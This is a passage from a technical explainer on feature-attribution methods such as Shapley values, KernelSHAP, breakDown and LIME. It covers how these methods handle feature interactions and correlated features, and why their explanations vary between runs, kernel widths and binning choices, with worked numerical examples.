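In the worst case, the program needs about 65,000 samples per feature for 99% of the estimates to fall within 0.01 of the true value, regardless of the number of features. Each sample takes two model runs, so ten features require 1.3 million runs. In the experiments, about a thousand samples per feature gave reasonably small errors. Most explanations took less than a minute on a laptop of the time, but for one model on a dataset with 279 features, each explanation took more than an hour.

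*Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation* (Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues, 2021) describes saving time by considering only groups of features up to a chosen size, on the reasoning that larger groups matter less to the Shapley value and take the most computation. This can fail when a rule joins several features. At (1,0,0,1), for example, limiting the groups to two features would give A2 a contribution of 0.04 instead of 0.21.

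### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, worked out which weights make a regression like LIME's, without the penalty, produce Shapley values. They named the values SHAP and the regression method KernelSHAP. A set that keeps k of the d features gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) × k × (d − k) ],

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. For each set, the regression uses v(S), the model's average output over redrawn values of the removed features.

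The weight is infinite when a set keeps all the features or none of them. The surrogate must therefore match the model exactly in both cases, so its intercept equals the average output, and its intercept and coefficients add up to f(x). In practice, the software imposes these two conditions directly. With ten features, a set that keeps one feature or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a set that keeps five has a weight of 0.0014. LIME's weights instead increase with the number of features kept.

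In the "or" case, the intercept is 3/4, so the two coefficients must add up to 1/4. Keeping only a gives an output of 1, which would require a coefficient of 1/4 for a, and the same holds for b. The coefficients can't both be 1/4, and the sets {a} and {b} have equal weight, so the best fit gives each feature 1/8, which is its Shapley value.

Lundberg and Lee argue that LIME's weights are chosen heuristically and violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Local accuracy means the surrogate's prediction for the instance equals f(x). Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every subset of the other features, the feature's attribution does not fall. When a LIME coefficient is a difference of averages, LIME violates only local accuracy. Consistency holds because the coefficient averages the feature's effects across many settings of the other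 features, so it cannot fall if none of those effects does.

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, had already compared the two sets of weights on decision trees. The choice of weights noticeably changed the size of the effects for a tree that used three of 100 features, and it reversed the direction of estimated effects for a tree that used all ten of its features. They also found that estimating Shapley values by regression was much more accurate than averaging over a small sample of feature orderings.

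### breakDown and the order of features

Staniak and Biecek published a second method, breakDown, alongside live. It starts from the model's average output and fixes the features at the instance's values one at a time. Each feature's contribution is the change in the average output when that feature is fixed, so the contributions always add up to f(x) minus the starting average.

Staniak and Biecek choose the order of the features greedily. The "step-up" version fixes, at each step, the feature that moves the average prediction furthest. The "step-down" version starts from the instance and releases, at each step, the feature that changes the prediction least. For the wine with 11 properties, a greedy search evaluates 66 sets of features instead of all 2,048.

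If features interact, the order determines who gets the credit. At (1,0,0,1), leaving out the irrelevant A4, the possible results are:

| Order | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A1, A3, A2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A2, A1, A3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A2, A3, A1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A3, A1, A2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A3, A2, A1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/3 | 5/24 | 5/24 |

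The step-up version fixes A1 first. A2 and A3 are then tied, because neither changes the average by itself. Whichever the program happens to fix last gets 0.5 and the other gets nothing, even though both have the same role in the rule.

Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, found the same problem in a random forest trained on the Titanic data. The model predicted a survival probability of 0.964 for a two-year-old boy in second class. When age came last in the order, his class lowered the prediction by about 7 percentage points and his age raised it by 81. In another order, class raised it by 48 points and age by 27. Age has a larger effect when it comes last because the second-class passengers in the average are mostly adults, and this one is a small child.

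Averaging each feature's contribution over all orders gives the Shapley values, which for this boy are 0.41 for age, 0.24 for class and −0.09 for sex. Because the average doesn't show how much the orders disagree, Gosiewska and Biecek suggest sampling many random orders and showing how much each contribution varies. In an additive model, the contributions don't vary with the order, so a wide spread is a sign of interactions.

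They also report that LIME's effects differ in direction from those of the other methods, with 0.41 for sex and −0.16 for age. All three of LIME's signs are the opposite of those of the Shapley values, so its numbers may refer to the probability of death rather than survival. If so, the methods differ only in the size of the effects.

### Can one number per feature be enough?

In an additive model, one number per feature is enough, because a feature's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others. When features interact, models that behave very differently can produce the same numbers.

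The model "a or b" can have the same Shapley values as a model that outputs 0.5 plus 0.25 for each true value. When a and b are both true, both models output 1, each has an average output of 0.75, and each feature's Shapley value is 1/8. But if a becomes false, "a or b" still outputs 1, while the other model outputs 0.75. If both become false, the outputs are 0 and 0.5. No calculation from the Shapley values could distinguish the two models.

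*Beyond feature attribution* (2026) notes that an additive summary includes the effects of interactions in the scores of individual features, and that users may then believe the model evaluates each feature independently.

The scores can also contradict each other. Suppose a model predicts a patient's chance of recovery from two drugs, and all four combinations are equally common in its data:

| Drugs taken | Predicted chance of recovery |
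|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 |
| Only A | 0.9 |
| Only B | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.5 |

For a patient who takes drugs A and B, A has a single-swap effect of −0.1, a Shapley value of 0 and a coefficient of +0.2 in LIME with a flat kernel. All three are correct averages. The single-swap effect is negative because the model predicts a better outcome for this patient, who already takes B, without A. LIME's coefficient is positive because A helps patients without B more than it harms those with B. The Shapley value gives equal weight to A's effect when B is unknown and its effect when B is known, and here the two cancel.

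Drug A has a Shapley value of zero even though it changes the prediction with or without drug B. This is a counterexample to Štrumbelj and Kononenko's conclusion that the contributions they compute reveal the influence of feature values whatever the model has learned. Each number is adequate for its own question, but the patient cannot learn from any of them that the drugs work against each other.

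### Reporting interactions separately

The obvious remedy is to give interactions their own numbers. Gosiewska and Biecek did this in iBreakDown, an extension of breakDown. It measures how far fixing two features together moves the average output, then subtracts the movements from fixing each one alone. If the remainder is large, the pair enters the explanation as a single item. For the boy on the Titanic, age and class together raise the predicted chance of survival by 53.5 points, and the credit no longer has to be divided between them.

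To see how often this matters, they explained 50 predictions from each of four models on 28 datasets, 5,600 in all. They report that about 71% of the explanations contain interactions, but the counts in their results give only 36%. For random forests the share is 51%.

The counts also include 15% of the explanations of models that were meant to be additive. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these cases to correlations in the data, but the output scale may also be responsible. Additive classifiers usually sum effects on the log-odds, and converting the sum to a probability creates interactions. For example, if two features each add 2 to log-odds of −3, adding either one alone raises the probability by 0.22, but adding it when the other is already present raises the probability by 0.46.

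Other methods extend Shapley values to groups of features. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index, which scores groups up to a chosen size, and mention drug combinations as a case where joint effects are central. According to *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026), n-Shapley values add interactions among up to n features, and if n equals the total number of features, they reproduce the model's behavior on all subsets exactly. A complete explanation soon becomes too long to read, because four features have 15 possible groups and ten have 1,023.

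Sensitivity analysts often use only two numbers per input. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2017), in *Is it possible to improve existing sample-based algorithm*, explain that the first-order index measures the share of the output's variance due to an input alone, while the total index also includes its interactions. In the four-feature model, A2 has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 2/3. A2 therefore matters only in combination with other features, but the two indices don't identify which ones.

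*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) applies a similar idea to single predictions. The method compares a feature's effect in the instance (its single-swap effect) with the effect of putting only that feature's value into other rows of the data. It then labels the feature as inactive, standalone, amplified, redundant, gated or reversed.

The labels can distinguish cases that an interaction score cannot. For example, the interaction is −0.25 both for "a or b" with both true and for "a and b" with a true and b false. In the first case a is redundant because b alone makes the result true, while in the second a is gated because it has no effect while b is false. In tests on eight real datasets, Oh found that 45–57% of the pairs of features with nearly equal Shapley values had different labels. He also found that the method was slightly worse than dedicated interaction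 scores at finding which features interact, and that the same labels could be derived from Shapley interaction values about as accurately.

Measuring two effects per feature can still miss an interaction. At (0,0,1,0), A2 has no effect in the instance because A1 is 0, and no average effect in other rows because A3 is equally likely to match A2 or not. Oh's rules would therefore label A2 inactive. Oh also reports the average absolute size of the interaction, which is 0.25 for A2 and shows that the feature matters.

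## What goes wrong when features are correlated?

When features are correlated, changing them independently creates perturbed copies that could not occur, such as a retired child. The training data contains nothing like these copies, so the model has to extrapolate, and the explanation can include large effects that don't occur in any real case. A program can avoid this by drawing only values that fit the rest of the instance. But this changes what the explanation measures, and it can then attribute an effect to a feature that the model ignores.

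### Copies unlike any real case

A copy is off-distribution if it is unlike anything in the model's training data, even if each of its values is ordinary. For example, census data contain seven-year-olds and retired people, but no retired seven-year-olds. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention this example in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, along with people who finished high school before they were born.

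Swapping a single feature's value produces off-distribution copies because the new value comes from the whole dataset, regardless of the instance's other features. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, replacing pregnancy at random leads to queries about pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Graying out patches of a photograph or removing words from a sentence can have the same effect.

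LIME's default for tables draws every feature independently, so most of its copies have the same problem. Suppose a table has ten numerical features in five pairs, and the two features in each pair always rise and fall together. With quartile bins, a copy has a 1 in 4 chance of putting both features of a given pair in matching bins, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so for all five pairs. Only about five of the 5,000 copies would be even roughly realistic. The weights don't correct this, because they don't depend on whether the values fit together.

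With its default settings for tables, LIME does not examine the model close to real data, although Hooker and Mentch exempt it from their criticism because they say it does. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) list the neglect of dependence between features among LIME's limitations.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose a table records the same yes/no fact in two columns, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The model is

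f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂).

On every real case the second term is zero and the model outputs x₁. At the instance (1, 1), the output is 1. Replacing x₁ by 0 gives the copy (0, 1), where the output is −10, so the effect is 11. Replacing x₂ by 0 gives (1, 0), where the output is 11, so the effect is −10. A reader would conclude that two strong influences nearly cancel in this prediction, although neither appears in any real case.

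EXPLAIN's average includes the instance's own value, which halves the effects to 5.5 and −5. Without a penalty, LIME's coefficients are 11 and −10 at any kernel width because the model is additive.

The training data do not determine the number 10 in the formula, because x₁ and x₂ are equal in every case. A model with 3 in its place would fit the data equally well, but the effects would be 4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂. With −1, the model would output x₂, and the effects would be 0 and 1.

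If the replacement preserves the correlation, both effects are zero, even though the output on real cases depends entirely on what both features record. When the program replaces x₁, it keeps x₂ = 1. Every real case with x₂ = 1 also has x₁ = 1, so the new value of x₁ is 1 and the copy is identical to the instance. The same happens when the program replaces x₂.

Shapley values avoid these zeros because they also include the case where neither value is known. With the same realistic replacement, the expected output rises from 0.5 in that case to 1 when both values are known, and each feature gets half of the increase, 0.25.

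### How large the errors can be

Hooker and Mentch (later version with Zhou, 2021) used data generated by a known rule to test the effect of correlation. Ten features took values between 0 and 1, and the outcome was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1, and features 6 to 10 had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only features 1 and 2 were correlated, with a correlation parameter of 0.9.

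Each of 50 simulations trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear model on 2,000 rows, then measured permutation importance, a global score of how much a model's error grows when one column is shuffled. Shuffling a column amounts to copying every row once and replacing only that feature's value with one from another row.

When the features were independent, the linear models, forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly. With the correlation, the linear models still ranked them correctly, but the forests and neural networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, which had the same weight, and often above feature 9, which had a larger weight. In a variant of the test, more data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

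A simpler simulation explains the forests' error. The outcome was feature 1 plus noise, and feature 2 was irrelevant but strongly correlated with feature 1. A forest trained on 200 points largely ignored feature 2 where it had data, but it had none in the corner where feature 1 is high and feature 2 is low. In that corner, some trees predicted the average outcome of points with high values of both features, and others predicted the average outcome of points with low values of both. Lowering only feature 2 could therefore move a copy into this corner and change the forest's output. Neural networks trained on separate samples instead disagreed widely with each other in the empty regions.

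Response curves for single instances had the same fault. They stayed fairly close to the true relationship over values that fit the instance's other features, but could be far from it elsewhere. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing the supported part of each curve as a solid line so readers know which part to trust.

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature test 50 times and found inflated scores only for the random forests. Their neural networks explained about 99% of the variance in new data, compared with 85% for the forests. A model that has learned a simple rule well may extrapolate it correctly, so correlation does not always distort the result.

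It can also distort the result severely. Borgonovo and colleagues trained a linear regression with pairwise interaction terms on 506 Boston housing records, with prices in thousands of dollars. The model explained 92% of the variance in the test data. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448, and one of the copies used to compute it had a predicted price of −1,000. The tax rate is strongly correlated with highway access, whose SHAP values went as low as about −400. These large values with opposite signs resemble the 11 and −10 in the example of two equal features.

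A random forest trained on the same housing data had much the same importance scores whether the copies were realistic or unrestricted. A forest predicts averages of outcomes in its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes even when it extrapolates.

### The dispute over replacement values

Independent replacement draws a feature's new value without regard to the other features, while conditional replacement draws it from the values that occur together with the rest of the instance. In the formula for the single-swap effect, the weight p(v) is the share of v in the whole dataset for independent replacement, and its share among cases that match the instance's other features for conditional replacement. If the features are independent, both methods give the same results.

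Supporters of independent replacement want to know what the model's function does with each input. Supporters of conditional replacement want explanations that use only realistic inputs, and they accept that correlated features share credit. The Shapley values at (1, 1) for four models that give identical outputs on every real case illustrate the difference:

| Model | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
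|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂) | 5.5, −5 | 0.25, 0.25 |

An engineer needs to distinguish these models because they would behave very differently if a database fault stopped one column from updating. A researcher who wants to know which information predicts the outcome can ignore the differences.

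#### The case for independent replacement

With independent replacement, a feature that the model ignores always gets an effect of zero, and the method does not need to know how the features depend on each other. However, many of the copies it queries the model on could not occur, so the effects can reflect arbitrary extrapolation. A model can also behave differently on unrealistic copies than on real inputs, so a feature that the model uses may not show up in the explanation.

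Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested both kinds of replacement on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, once with each kind of replacement. They then changed up to ten features to their average values, one after another in ranked order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the ranking from independent replacement.

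The result follows arithmetically because this model's log-odds are a weighted sum of the features. A feature's Shapley value under independent replacement is therefore its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature moves to its average. The test confirms that independent replacement describes the function, but not that a real applicant could change one feature without changing the others.

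#### The case for conditional replacement

Conditional replacement keeps the queries realistic only if the program correctly models how the features depend on each other. Even then, features the model ignores can receive credit. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) analyzes a model that outputs x₁ and ignores a correlated feature x₂. If x₂ matches x₁ with probability 0.9, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0.3 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂.

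Chen and colleagues found the same in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features to be explained, conditional replacement assigned it importance and lowered the importance of the others, although the model did not use it. An explanation of this kind therefore depends on which features the analyst includes.

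*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that crediting features with only an indirect influence can help to detect proxies. In redlining, for example, lenders used an applicant's neighborhood as a stand-in for race. Such credit does not prove that a model discriminates, though, because a correlation alone can produce it.

Chen and colleagues also describe a case in which conditional replacement worked better. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by their average Shapley value recovered more of the 40 with conditional than with independent replacement, because conditional replacement gave some credit to the genes the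 model had dropped. Elastic Net regression already spreads its weights across correlated genes, so the researcher could change the model instead of the explanation.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between independent and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends independent replacement for explaining the model and conditional replacement for exploring relationships in the data. This distinction clarifies what each number means, but it does not improve the reliability of the extrapolated model outputs that independent replacement uses.

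### Realistic copies for tables

EXPLAIN (Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, 2008) replaces a feature's value without regard to the other features, which is an approximation. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the method starts from a formula that weights each value by its probability given the other features. Estimating that probability can become infeasible with many features, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko used each value's overall frequency instead.

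Borgonovo and colleagues approximate the conditional draw in four steps:

1. Convert each feature's values to ranks, and the ranks to scores on a standard bell curve.
2. Predict the chosen feature's score from the scores of the other features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows and add them to the predictions.
4. Convert the new scores back to values of the feature.

If two features are equal, each predicts the other perfectly, so there are no errors to shuffle and the value stays the same. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the distribution of the real data if the features depend on each other the way normally distributed variables do (a Gaussian copula).

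In the ten-feature test, this method brought the scores of the linear models and neural networks close to the theoretical values for conditional replacement, with more variation for the forests. The theoretical importance of features 1 and 2 falls from about 0.17 to 0.03 when they become correlated, although their weights in the rule do not change. Conditional scores measure only the information a feature adds to the others, so the function can still use a feature that has a low score.

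The measured importance also depends on which remedy is used. For the regression on Boston housing, the importance of residential zoning was about 220 with unrestricted shuffling. It was 0.72 with the four steps above and 54 with a second method, which generates realistic substitutes known as knockoffs.

The new values can also come from real rows. A program can limit itself to rows that share the values it keeps, but with many numerical features, hardly any row matches exactly. Chen and colleagues report that Mase and colleagues extended this approach in 2019 with a measure of similarity, so that close matches also count. For a patient aged 44 with a blood pressure of 131, a cholesterol value could then come from patients of about the same age and blood pressure. Accepting less similar rows provides more rows to draw from but weakens the restriction, and accepting every row is the same as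 independent replacement.

Another option is to move a feature only a short distance. Accumulated local effects plots divide a feature's range into narrow intervals and compare the model's outputs at the two ends of the interval around each real value. Borgonovo and colleagues turned these differences into two importance scores. One gave features 1 and 2 the same importance as features 3 to 5 even when they were correlated, matching their equal weights in the rule, but the other was far from the theoretical values. Short steps do not help with exact duplicates, because any change to x₁ alone creates an impossible copy, and the slopes are still 11 and −10.

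Hooker and Mentch also recommend retraining the model without the feature, or with its column shuffled, and measuring how much accuracy falls on real rows. They applied the shuffled version to a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining, which suggests that other features carry much of the same information. Retraining measures whether the data contain a substitute for the feature, not how the original model used it.

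### Realistic copies for images

Neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, so replacing a patch with gray often produces something unlike a real photograph. Zintgraf and colleagues adapted EXPLAIN to images in their prediction difference analysis. For each patch of 10 × 10 pixels, the program draws ten replacements from a normal distribution that depends on the surrounding 14 × 14 area. It compares the average output with the original output, then moves to the next overlapping patch. Each pixel's effect is the average over all the patches that contain it.

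A patch gets a large effect only if it matters to the prediction and is hard to predict from its surroundings. Zintgraf and colleagues show example pictures in which the resulting maps concentrate more on the object than maps made with patches from the same position in other photographs. They do not test accuracy numerically. Computing one explanation took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

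Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, changed only LIME's replacement values. They replaced the gray patches with output from an inpainter, a neural network that generates plausible content from the rest of the picture. In one photograph of a freight car, LIME's graying out of parts of the background lowered the probability of the correct class from 0.832 to 0.003, even though the car was still visible.

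They also collected 100,000 gray copies of 200 photographs. The classifier assigned about 20.5% of them to three of its 1,000 classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a mushroom called hen-of-the-woods. The labels of the inpainted copies were spread almost evenly across the classes. Graying out a single patch entirely outside the object still changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for inpainting it.

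The improvement in the explanations was smaller. Agarwal and Nguyen drew a box around the region each explanation highlighted and compared it with a box people had drawn around the object. Inpainting reduced LIME's error rate from 28.05% to 26.55%. It also improved LIME's score on a deletion test, although that test blanks out pixels and so relies on unrealistic copies itself. The two versions performed about equally on a measure of how well the classifier recognizes the highlighted region alone.

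Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used an inpainter in a different method, which searches for a small region that preserves the prediction when the program replaces everything else. On 50,000 photographs, they compared several ways of filling in the rest:

| Fill | Recognition score (lower is better) | Error in locating the object |
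|---|---|---|
| Average color | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Inpainter | −0.021 | 57.0% |

The recognition score rewards small regions that the classifier still recognizes. Chang and colleagues argue that the location test is unsuitable because a compact explanation need not cover the whole object. They also acknowledge that the method can be no better than its inpainter. Agarwal and Nguyen found that when the inpainter had to create a background around a bird, it added feathers and beaks to that background. It did much better when it had to remove the bird and extend the existing background.

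A more realistic perturbation does not always remove a feature more completely. When Agarwal and Nguyen grayed out the birds in 1,000 photographs, a classifier still recognized 13.3% of the birds, probably because their outlines remained. It recognized 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after random noise, the least realistic of the three methods.

### Regional explanations

Amoukou and Brunel avoid artificial copies by grouping real rows. For each feature, their method, R-LOCO, trains a model without it and records how much worse the prediction becomes for each row. It then groups rows with similar patterns of losses. To explain an instance, it averages each feature's losses over the rows in that instance's group.

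In one test with a known answer, the outcome was X₁ + X₂ when X₆ was zero or negative and X₃ + X₄ otherwise. R-LOCO correctly identified 97% of the features in the active sum, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for Shapley values. In a harder test with interactions, the figures were 67%, 44% and 44%. All the features in these tests were independent, so the results are evidence of the methods' local accuracy but not of how they handle correlated features.

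Amoukou and Brunel also used two real datasets with dependent features, on diabetes and California housing. They replaced the features that each method ranked highest with zeros and measured how much the model's performance fell. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data and, for the top three features, on the housing data. But this evaluation can create unrealistic copies by replacing values with zeros, a problem that R-LOCO itself avoids.

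R-LOCO would also give both features zero in the example of two equal columns, because a model trained without one column can use the other. To find out that the information they share matters, an analyst would have to remove both columns together.

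## Why do repeated runs and different settings give different explanations?

Two LIME explanations of the same model can differ because of random sampling, different settings or a slight change in the instance. Each run draws new random copies of the instance, so the coefficients vary a little between runs. Drawing more copies reduces this variation but not the differences from the other two causes. The kernel width and the bins determine which average a coefficient estimates, and an instance that moves across the edge of a bin is compared with a different set of copies.

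EXPLAIN, which goes through the values of one feature at a time, makes no random draws, so chance does not affect it.

### Chance

A LIME coefficient is a difference between two averages, and its random error shrinks as the averages include more copies. If n copies have equal weight and a share r of them keep the feature, the standard error of the coefficient is about

s / √(n × r × (1 − r)),

where s is the typical size of the surrogate model's errors on the copies. Halving the random error takes four times as many copies.

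Suppose s is 0.2, the bins are quartiles, and two features would have coefficients of 0.05 and 0.04 with unlimited copies.

| Copies | Standard error of each coefficient | Runs that rank the weaker feature higher | Pairs of runs that disagree on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 31% | 43% |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 14% | 24% |
| 20,000 | 0.003 | 1.5% | 3% |

An error of 0.007 would hardly matter to someone reading the coefficients. But an explanation often lists only the top few features, and an error that small can change which ones appear.

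The theorem of Garreau and von Luxburg guarantees that the coefficients converge as the number of copies grows. It also gives a sufficient number of copies, which includes the factor 2¹⁵ × d⁷ × p⁸ for d features with p bins each. With ten features and four bins, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁶, and the remaining factors are all greater than 1. Processing that many copies at a million per second would take almost 700 years. With the default kernel width, model outputs between 0 and 1, and a 5% risk of an error above 0.1, the full expression gives about 3 × 10²⁰ copies.

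The theorem therefore proves convergence but gives no useful guarantee of stability at the default of 5,000 copies. That default may still be enough, because the number of copies the theorem requires is sufficient for the worst case but not always necessary. In Garreau and von Luxburg's experiments, 5,000 copies gave coefficients close to the predicted values. Repeated runs are needed to check whether 5,000 are enough for a particular model.

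### How much the explanations vary between runs

Most stability tests compare lists of top features using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. Two top-five lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67, and lists with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, explained a random forest that classifies breast tumors from 30 measurements. (Their method is unrelated to Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME.) They ran LIME 100 times on one tumor with 1,000 copies per run, and only three features appeared in every top-five list. In another 20 runs, the average index was 0.59 for the top five features and 0.61 for the single top feature. The same two features took the top two places in all 20 runs, but their order varied. These figures imply that one feature came first in 15 runs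 and the other in five.

The variation was much larger for a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken at 24 time points. LIME treats these as 600 separate features, so 1,000 copies provide fewer than two per coefficient. The index for the top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another.

Other explanations hardly vary between runs. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently chose the same five features, including race and age.

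A different measure can make the same explanations look more stable. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) compares whole lists of coefficients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when all the coefficients keep the same proportions. Linear LIME scored at least 0.98 on all eight datasets. Suppose one run gives six features the coefficients 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, and another run swaps the last two. The cosine similarity is 0.999, but the Jaccard index of the top-five lists is only 0.67. Cosine similarity is useful for readers who look at the large coefficients, while the Jaccard index is useful for those who look at which features are listed. Neither measure alone shows whether a coefficient changed sign, because the Jaccard index ignores signs and cosine similarity changes little when a small coefficient changes.

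Fixing the random seed makes every run identical, but it only hides the variation. The explanation still depends on which seed the user picked.

### Kernel width

Garreau and von Luxburg trained a kernel regressor, a model that predicts from similar training examples, on wine data. They then ran LIME 100 times at each of many kernel widths. One feature's coefficient was positive at some widths and negative at others. They call this worrying because the choice of width would determine whether a user concludes that the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

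The earlier model of two drugs that work against each other shows how this happens. For the patient who takes both, drug A changes the predicted chance of recovery by −0.2 when the copy keeps B and by +0.6 when it does not. If r is the weighted share of copies that keep B, the coefficient of A is

r × (−0.2) + (1 − r) × 0.6 = 0.6 − 0.8r.

At the default width for two features, 1.06, r is 0.61 and the coefficient is +0.11. At a width of 0.5, r is 0.88 and the coefficient is −0.10. The sign changes at a width of about 0.67. Both coefficients are correct, but a doctor asking about this patient needs the negative one, because the patient takes B. With bins, only an interaction can make the sign depend on the width.

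Even without bins, the explanation can change with the kernel width if the model's response to a single feature is curved. In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper used the R version of LIME without bins on a random forest that had learned a wavy curve. Near one instance, the curve has a slope of about −4.5. A kernel width of 0.08 recovered this slope, but a width of 2 gave an average slope of +0.64, which describes the whole curve.

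A narrow kernel makes the explanation more local, but fewer copies influence it, so chance matters more. Kopper showed this with a model whose output rises by 5 per unit of one feature up to a threshold and is flat beyond it. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the correct local slope. Wider kernels blended the sloped and flat parts, and below 0.1 the coefficients varied greatly over 100 runs. Kopper recommends the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable.

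This advice can be hard to follow with real data. Kopper also explained a forest that predicts daily bicycle rentals and recorded how often each feature made the top three at each width. For some days, a narrow range of widths gave stable local explanations. For many others, no width was both local and stable, because the top three features varied erratically at small widths and, as soon as they settled, matched the features that matter to the model overall.

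The spread of the copies can also change the explanation. Zhang and colleagues created data with eight features. A decision tree uses three of them to divide the cases into six regions, and a different rule determines the outcome in each region. LIME mostly picked the features that divide the regions, even when other features determined the outcome locally. When the researchers reduced the spread to a tenth for an instance in one region, LIME found the three features that mattered there.

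### The number of bins

Take a linear model with slope b for a feature whose values are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and an instance with a value just above 0. The earlier formula for linear models gives these coefficients:

| Bins | Means of the bins | Mean of the instance's bin | Average of the other means | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −7.5, −2.5, 2.5, 7.5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.3 × b |
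| 5 | −8, −4, 0, 4, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this with a linear model of ten such features. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but all ten were close to zero with five. Using more copies does not change either result, because each is the exact answer for the bins used.

The zero coefficient is defensible for this instance, although Garreau and von Luxburg object that a change of bins should not erase a meaningful feature from the explanation. A value near 0 is average, so it moves the prediction neither up nor down compared with a typical case, and the single-swap effect is also close to zero. The four-bin result of 3.3 × b describes the average case between 0 and 5. The feature still affects the model's predictions, so reading a coefficient of zero as "unused" is a mistake with either number of bins.

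### A small change in the instance

LIME uses only the bin that a value falls in, so its explanations are stable as long as no value moves to another bin. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this by explaining the prediction for one wine and then for others whose values fell in the same bins. They found no differences between the explanations beyond chance.

At the edge, the explanation can jump. In the earlier example of a risk score that rises by 0.01 per year, a patient aged 44 has a coefficient of −0.11 for age. At 46, the patient is in the next bin, where the mean age is 52 instead of 38, and the coefficient is

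0.01 × [52 − (25 + 38 + 70) / 3] = +0.08.

The score itself has risen by only 0.02. Between the ages of 31 and 44, it rises by 0.13, but the explanation stays the same.

Such crossings are common when there are many features. A feature value that moves up by one percentile has about a 3% chance of crossing one of the three quartile edges. If an instance has ten independent features and each moves by one percentile, the chance that at least one crosses an edge is 26%. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that these jumps may explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported in 2018 when they compared explanations of similar instances.

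When a feature's value crosses a bin boundary, it mainly changes that feature's coefficient. With equal weights, each coefficient measures the difference between the average output when the feature is in the instance's bin and the average when it is elsewhere. The other features vary over their full ranges regardless of the instance's values, so their coefficients stay the same when one feature crosses. At the default kernel width they change little, but with a narrow kernel they can change more if the features interact.

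Using more bins makes each jump in the explanation smaller for a smooth model, but adds more bin edges where jumps can occur. Without bins, the explanation changes gradually with the instance, though it can still change quickly if the kernel is narrow and the model's response is strongly curved.

Small changes in the model have little effect on the coefficients. If retraining changes the output by at most 0.01 everywhere, each of the two averages in a coefficient changes by at most 0.01, so the coefficient changes by at most 0.02.

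### Choosing the number of copies by a test

The simplest remedy for chance is to use more copies, but a user does not know in advance how many are enough. Zhou and colleagues let a statistical test decide. Their method, S-LIME, builds the list of features one at a time with the Lasso. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It finds the two candidate features that correlate most strongly with what the surrogate model has not yet explained.
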